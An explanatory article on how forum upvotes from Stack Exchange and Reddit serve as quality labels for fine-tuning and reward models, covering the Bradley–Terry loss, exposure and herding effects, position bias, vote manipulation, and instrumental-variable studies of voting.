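# Community upvotes as quality labels for fine-tuning data: how they are distorted, what models learn from them, and how to correct them

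## How do forum votes become training labels?

Large language models first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a much smaller set of examples so that they answer questions instead of merely continuing a document. Someone has to decide which answers are good. Companies pay people to write and compare answers, which is slow and expensive. Many developers also take a cheaper approach, collecting questions and answers from public forums and using members' votes in place of paid judgments. The vote total then serves as a quality label, which records how good a training example is or which of two examples is better.

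The usual sources are Stack Exchange and Reddit. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, each on one subject. The oldest and largest is Stack Overflow, which covers programming. Reddit has many thousands of discussion boards, called subreddits, on almost any subject.

### Voting, sorting and acceptance

Members of a Stack Exchange site can vote each answer up or down, and the answer's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. According to Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010), votes are meant to move good content to the top of the page and wrong content to the bottom, and to give reputation to people who consistently provide useful content. Reputation is a points total that brings privileges on the site. A Stack Overflow help page, *What should I do when someone answers my question?*, asks members to vote up answers that are helpful and well-researched.

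Skeet (2009), one of the site's best-known contributors, hoped in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* that casual visitors would soon understand that the highest-voted answers are likely to be the best. Skeet added that this isn't always true but is a reasonable rule of thumb. Curators of training data have relied on much the same rule ever since.

Stack Overflow historically required 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote. By November 2025, it had opened "free votes" to newcomers who had not yet earned those points (Stack Overflow, 2025). Older votes therefore come from people who already had some standing on the site.

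Stack Overflow sorts answers by score by default, highest first, though readers can choose another order, such as oldest first. On most of the network's other sites, the accepted answer also affects the order. The asker can accept one answer by giving it a checkmark, which earns its author 15 reputation points. The FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself, advises askers to pick the answer that helped them most personally. Askers can move the checkmark at any time but often don't. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, some never return to accept an answer, and those who do may leave the checkmark in place when a better answer arrives. The FAQ also warns that a question with an accepted answer is less likely to attract further attention, so later answers may get fewer readers.

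Acceptance affects votes because the accepted answer is usually pinned to the top of the page, whatever its score. Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers in September 2021, sorting them by votes like any other answer, and let the other sites in its network choose. Mathematics, Physics and Ask Ubuntu also stopped, while Super User, Code Review and Puzzling kept the pin. A dataset that spans the network therefore contains some answers that reached the top by votes and others that were there because one person accepted them.

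Reddit has a simpler system, in which each user has one vote per post and may change it later. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8, as *What Is Reddit?* explains. Replies to a question are comments, which are scored the same way. *What Is Reddit?* describes a default order that puts the highest-scoring comments at the top, and alternatives such as "new" and "controversial", which is for items with many upvotes and many downvotes. Reddit has no site-wide counterpart to the accepted answer.

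*What Is Reddit?* quotes Rebecca Tarsa's observation that people on Reddit upvote far more than they downvote, even in subreddits that allow both. A low score may therefore mean only that few people voted.

Much of this material is old. Programmers asked only 1,304 new questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the network's public query tool. Old answers can still gain votes, but the vast majority of the site's more than 24 million questions are from earlier years, and many of the votes were cast while the accepted answer was still pinned.

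### Imitation, preference pairs and reward models

Developers can train a model on forum answers in two ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on a family of openly released models, describes a typical procedure. Each training sample joins a prompt and an answer, with a special marker between them. The model predicts the text piece by piece, and training adjusts its parameters to make the pieces of the answer more probable, ignoring errors on the prompt. The procedure doesn't compare answers with one another, so any judgement of their quality has to be made when the examples are chosen. The model learns whatever those examples contain, including their tone, length and mistakes.

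The alternative is to train on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question and a label for the preferred one. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a number estimating how much people would prefer that answer. They usually build the reward model from an ordinary language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

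The pairs contain no such numbers, only winners and losers. To get from one to the other, developers rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the question, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other answer, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's output. The Bradley–Terry probability, in the form that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, use for forum data, is

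$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

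$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which is the average, over all pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labelled winner. If the labelled winner is ahead by 2, the pair adds about 0.13 to the sum before averaging. If it is behind by 2, the pair adds about 2.13. The pull of each pair on the gap is one minus the probability of the labelled winner, so a pair that contradicts a gap of 2 pulls about seven times as hard as a pair that agrees with it. Wrong labels are therefore not harmless clutter. They pull hardest in just those cases where the reward model already had the order right.

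The formula also leaves out how clear the preference was. Meta's team had asked its paid annotators to mark how much better the preferred answer was, such as significantly or slightly better, and it added a margin to the loss that required a wider gap for clearer preferences. When the label is based only on which forum answer scored higher, a win by 50 to 30 gets the same label as a win by 31 to 30.

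The reward model then guides the language model's training. In rejection sampling, one of the methods in *Llama 2*, the language model writes many answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning uses the same rewards to adjust the language model step by step. With either method, if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, the language model learns to produce that feature more often.

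### From scores to labels

For imitation training, the curator takes the top-voted answer in a forum thread, often requiring a minimum score, and uses it as an example for the model to copy. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2023 for part of LIMA, a set of about a thousand training examples.

To make a preference pair, the curator takes two answers with different scores from the same thread and labels the higher-scored one as preferred. A thread with five answers, all with different scores, yields ten pairs. Nobody has to write new answers or compare existing ones, because the forum's readers have already voted.

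An early large-scale version of the pairing recipe came from the AI company Anthropic. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did not use the raw Stack Exchange vote total $v$ but converted it to a coarser score,

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+v)\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

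and assigned $-1$ to any answer with a negative total. Under this conversion an answer with 1 vote gets a 1, an answer with 30 votes gets a 5, and an answer with 1,000 votes gets a 10. Each further point takes roughly a doubling of the votes. All totals from 22 to 44 fall on the same value, so small differences between well-liked answers vanish, which is sensible if one thinks small differences are mostly luck. The asker's checkmark is worth about as much as doubling the vote.

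The recipe produced 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and another 1.1 million from Reddit. Askell and colleagues used these plentiful but rough pairs for preference model pre-training, a preliminary round before the reward model trained on a small number of careful human comparisons. This round helped the model learn more from those few comparisons. The paper also found that learning to rank answers worked much better than learning to copy good ones across the range of objectives it tested, which is a general reason to prefer pairs to imitation.

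Much larger companies soon used votes too. *Llama 2* lists 2,919,326 comparisons that Meta gathered for reward modelling, of which 1,038,480, or about 36%, come from Stack Exchange. Another 74,882 come from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs Reddit comments by score. The proportions used in training were different. The helpfulness reward model trained on all of Meta's own helpfulness data plus an equal amount from all other sources, so Stack Exchange could make up at most about a third of the mix. For the safety model, its maximum share was below a tenth.

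Meta's team had first used the outside data only as a starting point while it collected its own annotations. It kept the outside data because its experiments showed no harm from it, and because the team thought it might help the reward model generalise and make that model harder for the language model to exploit. This is mild evidence in favour of using votes as one data source among several.

In the same report, Meta's helpfulness model picked the higher-scored Reddit comment 80.0% of the time on the Stanford test set, but agreed with Meta's own paid annotators on only 63.2% of their pairs. SteamSHP-XL, a smaller public reward model from the team that built the Stanford dataset, scored 75.7% on the Reddit pairs and 52.8% on Meta's, barely better than chance. Meta's pairs were hard for every outside model (GPT-4 reached 58.6%), partly because many of them compared two similar answers, so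 the low score alone doesn't show that votes make bad labels. Still, a reward model can evidently learn to predict Reddit scores well and remain poor at predicting what Meta's annotators wanted.

The practice has since grown. In 2025 Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University trained on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) trained reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. LitBench, a collection of short stories with labels from Reddit votes, supplied some of the 60,000 training pairs and is also one of the paper's seven tests.

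Votes can also affect an experiment's results without being used in training. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (Ling, Kong and colleagues, November 2026) used LitBench's ready-made preference model to judge creative writing. The preference model scored the paper's modified version of Llama 3 higher than the original in 88.2% of comparisons. The paper also measured creativity in other ways, but this figure depends on what Reddit readers upvoted.

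### Exposure and approval

How many votes an answer collects depends on how many people saw it and on how those people reacted. The simplest way to write this down is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = n \times a,$$

where $S$ is the score, $n$ is the exposure (how many potential voters saw the answer) and $a$ is the net approval per viewer, meaning the share of viewers who upvote minus the share who downvote. Most viewers do neither, so $a$ can be small even for an excellent answer.

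Now take a thread with two answers. A thousand people see answer A, and its net approval is 5%. Three hundred people see answer B, and its net approval is 10%. The expected scores are

$$S_A = 1000 \times 0.05 = 50, \qquad S_B = 300 \times 0.10 = 30.$$

A curator who turns this thread into a preference pair labels A as preferred, although twice as large a share of B's readers liked it. B would have scored 100 if a thousand people had viewed it and the same share had approved. A curator who wants a single answer for the model to imitate also picks A. The logarithmic conversion still ranks A higher, with a 6 to B's 5. The two would have tied only if the asker had accepted B.

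In general, A has the higher expected score whenever its advantage in exposure is larger than B's advantage in approval ($n_A/n_B > a_B/a_A$). Here the exposure ratio is 3.3 and the approval ratio is 2. If all the votes are upvotes and readers decide independently, chance will typically move A's score about 7 points from its expected value and B's about 5, but A will still score higher about 99 times in 100.

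Pairing answers from the same thread removes the distortion caused by a question's popularity, because a popular question brings more traffic to all its answers. The distortion remains when a curator gathers answers from many threads for a model to imitate and keeps everything above a minimum score. A cutoff of 20 would keep an answer that 2% of 10,000 viewers upvoted, which scores 200, and drop one that 10% of 100 viewers upvoted, which scores 10.

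Whether millions of pairs like A and B would mislead a reward model is less obvious than it may seem. For positive expected scores the comparison splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{S_A}{S_B} = \log\frac{n_A}{n_B} + \log\frac{a_A}{a_B}.$$

The reward model receives only the text, not $n$. If exposure is unrelated to the text, so that a good answer is as likely to get extra views as a bad one, it flips labels in both directions. These flips add noise to the preferences without reversing them, and with enough pairs the reward model can still learn which kinds of answer readers approve of. But if hastily written answers tend to appear first and so get more views, signs of haste in the text will go along with higher scores, and the reward model will learn to favour them however many pairs it trains on.

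To take a single score gap at face value, a curator must assume that the two scores come from independent judgements of equally visible answers. Across a large training set, visibility can differ as long as the differences are unrelated to the answers' content. The votes must still be independent, because the formula uses one fixed $a$ for all of an answer's readers. The first reader sees a score of zero beside the answer, while the thousandth may see 49. If the displayed score affects how people vote, $a$ changes as the score changes, and a few early votes could shift all the later ones.

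## Do early votes change the votes that follow?

Ordinary voting records can't easily show whether early votes change later ones, because an answer that gets upvotes both early and late may have gained from the early ones or may just be good. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) estimates that ordinary regressions on Stack Exchange logs overstate the effect of initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. A more reliable method is to assign early votes at random, so that the items that receive them are as good on average as the items that don't. Researchers can then attribute a later difference in average votes to the early votes.

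### One random vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Science* in 2013. They ran it on an unnamed news-discussion site similar to Reddit, where they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups between December 2010 and May 2011. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received a downvote, and the other 95,290 received no initial vote. The site's users didn't know about the experiment.

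The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote. MIT News reports that the treated comments finished with scores 25% higher than the untreated ones and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. Users cast 308,515 later ratings in all, about three per comment, so the 25% increase comes to no more than about one point on average, though one point is enough to decide a preference pair.

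Some readers followed an artificial downvote with another, while others upvoted the comment to compensate, apparently because they thought the downvote unfair. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, explains that the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores. Readers did not make a similar effort to correct undeserved upvotes.

The higher scores could also have come from a change in who voted, if an upvote attracted people who tend to upvote. The team followed the same users over time and found little sign of this. Treated comments attracted more votes overall, but the same kinds of voters also gave a larger share of upvotes. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the effect.

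The team found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but couldn't detect it in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The IT result is encouraging for anyone training on Stack Overflow, but it is weak evidence. With about 4,000 upvoted comments spread over seven topics, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment with a video-on-demand service, gives some reason to take the result seriously. It tentatively proposes that people herd less in their ratings when they have outside information about quality. Programmers can get that information by running the code in an answer, while readers of a political argument have no such test.

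### The same experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the University of Illinois then tried random votes on Reddit itself. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) covers posts, the submissions that open a thread. Between September 2013 and January 2014, the researchers' program picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and, after a random delay of up to an hour, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal odds. Four days later it recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups.

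Across 93,019 posts, an early upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and an early downvote lowered it by 5.15%. These averages depend heavily on a few very popular posts. At least half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and the extra upvote left the median unchanged. The upvote mainly increased a post's chance of becoming very popular, and upvoted posts were 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

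For a curator of answers, comments matter more than posts. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) also reports a parallel experiment on 96,486 comments. An artificial downvote cut a comment's final score by 37.4% on average. An artificial upvote had no clear effect on the average score, though tests on the whole distribution of scores did detect an effect. An upvote added an hour after the comment appeared had no clear effect, whereas late votes on posts had almost as strong an effect as immediate ones.

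| Experiment | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, comments on an unnamed site | Final score up 25% | No net change |
| Glenski and colleagues, Reddit posts | Up 11% | Down 5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit comments | No clear change in the average | Down 37% |

The comment figures are less reliable than the post figures. If comments had been assigned with equal odds, each group should have had about 32,000, give or take a few hundred, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952. Something other than chance affected which comments ended up in the data, and it may have affected the scores too.

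Downvotes did lasting damage to comments on Reddit but not on the site in the 2013 experiment, plausibly because readers can only correct an unfair downvote if they see the comment. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger think that in a large thread a single downvote may have been enough to push a comment out of view. The site in the 2013 experiment did not sort its comments by popularity, as the LessWrong post *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system* points out, so a downvoted comment stayed where readers could see it and correct the downvote.

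### Opinion and place

An early upvote can raise an answer's final score in three steps:

1. The next reader sees a higher number and becomes more willing to upvote.
2. The higher score moves the answer up the page.
3. More people see the answer in its new place, and because forum users upvote far more than they downvote, more viewers usually means more points.

The extra points then restart the cycle. In the formula $\mathbb{E}[S] = n \times a$, the first step raises $a$, the net approval per viewer, and the other two raise $n$, the exposure.

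The difference matters when correcting the labels. If a curator knew how many people had seen each answer, dividing its upvotes by that number would correct for the advantage of a higher position on the page, but not for readers who upvoted because others already had.

The 2013 experiment comes close to isolating the first step, since votes didn't move comments up or down the page. The Reddit experiments measured all three steps together. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility, but they didn't record each comment's position in its thread, so for comments they couldn't separate the effect of opinion from the effect of position.

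An earlier experiment with music comes closer to separating them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and their choices served as the measure of quality. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

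In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so a song's download count didn't affect its position. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Visible counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds of each experiment and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were larger in the sorted column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

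*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzed these data to test whether the rankings improved as more people took part. In the first experiment, the correlation between a song's popularity rank and its quality rank averaged 0.63 over the first half of the downloads and 0.78 over the second half. Independent choices would have given about 0.79. When the songs were listed in a column sorted by popularity, the correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choices. Visible counts alone therefore did little lasting harm to the order of the songs, and sorting by popularity appears to have done more. The comparison isn't perfect, because the change from a grid to a long column also made some songs harder to reach.

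### Two equally good answers

A simple model shows how much one early vote could matter if later voters only followed the crowd. Suppose answers A and B are equally good and each starts with a weight of 1. One early reader upvotes A, so the weights become 2 and 1. Each later vote goes to A or B with a probability proportional to that answer's current weight, and adds 1 to that weight. This model is called a Pólya urn, and is usually described as drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back with another of the same colour.

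A's expected share of the total weight never changes. If A has $a$ out of a total of $N$, its expected share after the next vote is

$$\frac{a}{N}\cdot\frac{a+1}{N+1} + \frac{N-a}{N}\cdot\frac{a}{N+1} = \frac{a}{N}.$$

The leading answer's share of the votes starts at two thirds and, on average, ends there, because nothing in the process moves the average back towards the even split that two equally good answers should have.

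The average conceals a wide range of outcomes. The probability that A gets exactly $k$ of the next $n$ votes works out as

$$P(k) = \frac{2(k+1)}{(n+1)(n+2)},$$

which rises in a straight line from $k=0$ to $k=n$. After many votes, A's final share $x$ therefore has the probability density $2x$ between 0 and 1, and the probability that A finishes ahead is

$$\int_{1/2}^{1} 2x\,dx = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

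A curator who turns such threads into preference pairs will label A the better answer three times out of four, only because of the first vote.

In the urn model, keeping only pairs with a big gap between the scores makes the problem worse, because it removes close contests and keeps those in which early luck was amplified. Half of all threads end with one answer holding at least three times the weight of the other, and A leads in seven out of eight of those.

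### Why the urn is too pessimistic

The urn model ignores quality and assumes that people vote in proportion to the current weights. If A has 80% of the weight, the next vote goes to A 80% of the time. Van de Rijt shows that this is the borderline case, because a worse option keeps its lead only if later voters choose it at least as often as earlier voters did. If 95% of earlier voters chose it but only 55% of the next ones do, its lead shrinks, which weakens its influence on the people after them, and the better option gradually recovers.

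Van de Rijt reviewed six earlier sets of experiments and found that people consistently followed the crowd less than the borderline requires. In one of them, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed a music chart, giving the most popular song the count and place of the least popular, and so on. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with their false counts. But wherever the swap had favoured the worse of two songs, the better one regained ground before the experiment ended.

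Van de Rijt then ran a new experiment with 5,068 people recruited online, who made seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, pieces of music and environmental proposals. When people saw no vote counts, 31% to 41% of them, depending on the pair, chose the less popular option. Van de Rijt gave that option a false starting lead of more than 100 votes to fewer than 10, and it lost the lead in all seven cases.

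The result changed in another version, where popularity also determined what people could see. Participants saw only the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen, so an option's exposure was proportional to its popularity. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven cases. This again suggests that the second and third steps are more dangerous than the first.

Forums fall somewhere between the two versions, because readers can scroll down to the less popular answers but many won't. Correction also requires enough voters. The first hundred people in the experiment split about evenly between the two options, and it took hundreds more to restore the better one's lead. Correcting for one misleading early vote should take far fewer people, but Glenski and Weninger found that most Reddit comments never get any votes. Self-correction is therefore a much better reason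 to trust the order of answers in a busy thread than in a quiet one.

The urn also omits downvotes and late answers, and it assumes every voter chooses one answer, when forum readers often upvote both or neither. The starting weights are another assumption. If each answer began with a weight of 10 instead of 1, the same early upvote would give A a 59% chance of finishing ahead, not 75%. The 75% figure applies when voters have very little information besides the score.

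### Buying the first few votes

Early votes are therefore attractive to anyone who wants to promote an answer. In the original urn, one extra vote at the start gives A a 75% chance of winning, two give it 87.5%, and four give it 97%. If both answers already have a weight of 50, one extra vote gives A only a 54% chance.

Real readers are less easily influenced, and extra artificial votes may attract few additional real ones. In a field experiment that van de Rijt reanalyses, product reviews that started with four artificial positive ratings later received no more ratings from other people than reviews that started with one. The Reddit researchers subtracted their own votes before measuring anything, but a curator doesn't know which votes to subtract, so a bought vote distorts the label even if it influences no other voters.

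When scores are low, a few extra votes can reverse the label on a pair of answers. Two are enough if the answer receiving them trails by one. Anthropic's logarithmic conversion does little to prevent this, because going from 0 votes to 2 raises the converted score by two points, as much as going from 100 votes to about 400.

The most direct test of fake votes on a forum is an old one by the consulting firm Thinkst, whose researchers used 50 fake accounts on a Reddit computer security board with more than 130,000 subscribers. Vice reports that they easily pushed posts to the board's front page, though moderators identified 20 of the accounts. On a news board with over six million subscribers, they had less success promoting posts but still lowered one from 70 points to 30. They advised starting the downvotes as soon as possible, before a post could attract genuine support.

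In *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) read 1,697 posts from the network's discussion sites and found that the most commonly reported type of reputation fraud was the voting ring, in which friends or duplicate accounts upvote one another. In one version, a member asks a question, friends answer it, and everyone upvotes everyone else. The asker can also accept a friend's answer, which adds another point to its score in Anthropic's conversion.

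Mazloomzadeh and colleagues built two programs to spot suspicious users on Stack Overflow. One detects small groups whose members mostly interact with each other, and the other detects sudden jumps in reputation. Stack Overflow had already taken reputation away from about 60–80% of the users they flagged, but it often penalised only one or two members of a suspicious group.

More recent work has studied Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users rate proposed corrections to posts. X designed it to resist one-sided voting. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) simulated coordinated new accounts trying to get pending notes published. They succeeded for 2.1% of notes with up to five accounts, 32.1% with up to ten, and 69.5% with up to twenty. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters working together to bury helpful notes with a particular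 slant. As the number of coordinated raters grew, the proportion of targeted notes that were published fell from around 20% to around 1%. Forum scores that simply total upvotes and downvotes have no defence against one-sided voting, so they should be even easier to manipulate.

Nobody outside the platforms knows how many votes in the training data come from such schemes, since Stack Overflow doesn't publish information about them. Scattered rings of students upvoting each other's homework would mostly add noise, because their answers have little in common. A company that promoted its product in thousands of threads would be a bigger problem, because a reward model trained on those threads could learn that naming the product is a sign of a good answer.

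## How much do position, posting time and the author's reputation matter?

On a forum that sorts answers by score, an early vote changes both an answer's displayed score and its position on the page. The Reddit experiments measured the two effects together. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, tried to separate them using an experiment on paid workers and a change Stack Exchange once made to its sorting rule.

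### The pull of the top

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw ten questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners and picked the answer they thought was most correct for each question. The page showed either the two oldest or the eight oldest answers from the site. For 270 workers, the answers appeared in random order without scores. Another 228 saw a score beside each answer, which the researchers told them was the number of people who had chosen that answer before. The scores were actually random numbers, and the page sorted the answers by them, so the order was random for this group too.

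When no scores were shown, workers favoured answers near the top of a list of eight but the lower answer in a pair, which the researchers couldn't explain. Showing scores shifted choices towards the top, with the upper answer in a pair getting 58% of the choices and the upper four of eight getting 68%. The order was random, so this can't be because the better answers were at the top.

Burghardt and colleagues then compared answers that occupied the same position but had different invented scores. They found no significant link between an answer's score and its chance of being chosen, and concluded that apparent popularity adds little once position is held fixed. But showing workers the scores did affect their choices, raising the upper of two answers from less than half of the choices to 58%. Workers seem to have used the scores to see which answer was ahead, and to have cared little about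 how far ahead it was.

Paid workers on a test page may not behave like forum members, so the researchers also examined real votes. Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that it listed them in random order. This change was a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that works roughly like random assignment. Tied answers display the same score, so the score can't explain a difference in their votes between the two periods.

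The main comparison used about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it. When the older of two tied answers always came first, it was up to 30% more likely to get the next vote than when the order was random. The advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers in the thread. With 15 answers, the older one's chance was about 45% when it always came first and about 35% when the order was random. Random order puts it first half the time, so its chance in the lower place must have been about 25%, and moving up one place nearly doubled that chance.

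An earlier analysis of the same rule change found no significant position effect, apparently because it pooled threads of all sizes. The comparison is also between Stack Overflow's first year and the next five, when the site and its users were different. However, the researchers got similar results using only the six months before and after the change.

In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) had already found signs of the same pattern in 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. They used a dozen facts about each answer to predict which answer a voter would choose. The best predictors were the answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the thread, and both mattered more as the number of answers grew. This evidence is only correlational, since good answers also rise to the top. But voters were more likely to choose an accepted answer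 after the asker had accepted it than before, even though acceptance doesn't improve the text. Some of that increase may come from the old rule that pinned accepted answers to the top.

Askers relied on an answer's position and length even more than voters did, and the correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2. These findings are a reason to doubt the extra point Anthropic gives the accepted answer. The asker knows whether a solution worked, but may have accepted the first one that did.

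Content still affects how people vote. In the experiment with paid workers, the same answers tended to be popular with and without scores once the researchers averaged over position. The correlation between the two groups was 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for eight. People had fairly consistent preferences, but position distorted how often they acted on them.

### Can a worse answer stay on top?

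Van de Rijt's experiments suggested that a large crowd can correct a misleading start. Busy threads have more voters, which should help with this, but they also have more answers, which makes position matter more. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) worked out when the crowd fails to recover.

The researchers gave 1,769 workers questions with numerical answers, such as how many dots a picture contained. A third of the workers wrote their own guesses, which showed how people judged each question unaided. The others chose between two possible answers. Workers picked the upper answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% of the time when it was labeled as the more popular one.

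The researchers explained these choices with a simple model. A reader picks at random with probability $g$. Otherwise, the reader picks the top answer regardless of content with probability $b$, and judges the content in the remaining cases. Let $q$ be the share of such judgements that favour the better answer. When the better answer is in second place, its chance of getting the next vote is

$$\frac{g}{2} + (1-g)(1-b)\,q.$$

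It catches up reliably only if this is more than one half, which simplifies to

$$q > \frac{1}{2(1-b)}.$$

Random choices cancel out because they help both answers equally. In the group that saw the popularity label, $b$ was about 0.2, so the better answer needed to win at least 62.5% of the judgements based on content. Below that level, the worse answer can stay in first place indefinitely. In the researchers' simulations, even 20,000 votes didn't correct the order.

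Suppose 60% of content-based judgements favour the better answer, and use the values from those simulations, $b = 0.2$ and $g = 0.09$. The better answer gets 66% of the votes while it is on top but only 48% while it is second. If both answers start with equal votes, the better one ends up ahead about 90% of the time, because it usually gets to the top early and stays there. If it starts ten votes behind, it does so only about 44% of the time. A ten-vote head start is quite possible for an answer that was alone on the page for a few hours.

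This model is less pessimistic than the urn model, in which quality has no effect. A clearly better answer eventually wins, and a worse answer can win only when the two are fairly close in quality. That limits the harm to a training set, since a wrong label on a close pair teaches only a small mistake. It also fits the music experiment, in which the success of middling songs was the hardest to predict. But the model assumes that each reader chooses exactly one of two options, and the value of $b$ comes from people estimating dots and shapes, so the 62.5% threshold shouldn't be applied directly to Stack Overflow.

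### What instruments add to the voting records

The two experiments with paid workers cover about 17,000 choices, while the forums' own records cover millions of votes. But in those records, good answers tend to get early votes, a high position and later votes, whether or not one causes another. Dev and colleagues tried to get around this problem with instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't run an experiment.

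A standard example is the effect of education on earnings. Able people tend to stay in education longer and might have earned more anyway, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of education with the effect of ability. Economists look for something that changes how much education people get but is otherwise unrelated to their pay, such as how close they live to a college. If people near a college earn more, and distance affects earnings only through education, the difference must be due to education.

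Here earnings are the outcome, education is the exposure (the suspected cause, in a sense of the word that has nothing to do with how many people saw an answer), and distance is the instrument. An instrument has to meet three conditions:

1. It is related to the suspected cause.
2. It affects the outcome only through that cause.
3. It has no common cause with the outcome.

Data can confirm the first condition, but researchers have to argue for the other two.

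To study herding and position, Dev and colleagues split each question's voting history into an early period and a later one. In their main analysis, the early period ended once the question's answers had received 5% of their total votes. They tested whether an answer's score and position at that point affected the votes it received later. As instruments, they used the time between the question and the answer, and the order in which the answers were posted.

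The first regression predicts each answer's early score and position from its timing and its author's reputation. The second measures how well those predicted values explain the later votes. If timing is unrelated to quality, this removes differences in early success that come from quality. The table gives the estimates for the three Stack Exchange sites in the study.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, with instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, with instruments |
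|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The effects of early votes and position can't be compared directly because one is measured in votes and the other in places. Compared with the corrected estimates, ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by 1.8 to 2.3 times and understated the effect of position by up to 1.9 times. The 1.9 figure comes from English alone, and on Mathematics the correction made almost no difference to the estimated effect of position.

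The weakest assumption is that timing affects later votes only through early votes and position. People who answer late can read the earlier answers and improve on them. Early answers may be hasty, or may come from experts who already knew the solution. Dev and colleagues adjust for the author's reputation, but acknowledge that it isn't a real measure of expertise. If the opening period ends before the last answer arrives, that answer also has less time to collect later votes. These problems have opposing effects, so the corrected figures could be too high or too low.

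Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) object in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* that the method can't separate social influence from position. Two instruments are in principle enough to separate two causes, but the two used here are closely related, because the answer with the shortest delay in a thread is always the first answer. The study they criticize gives good reason to think that ordinary regressions overestimate herding, but it doesn't precisely separate the effect of herding from that of position.

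### The author's name

Beside each answer, Stack Exchange shows the author's reputation points and the number of gold, silver and bronze badges they have earned for past achievements. Dev and colleagues found that points had a small effect on votes and badges had a larger one. Gold badges, the rarest, had the largest effect, which ordinary regression underestimated by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The small effect of points is consistent with *The Myopia of Crowds*, which found that an author's reputation was a weak predictor of votes.

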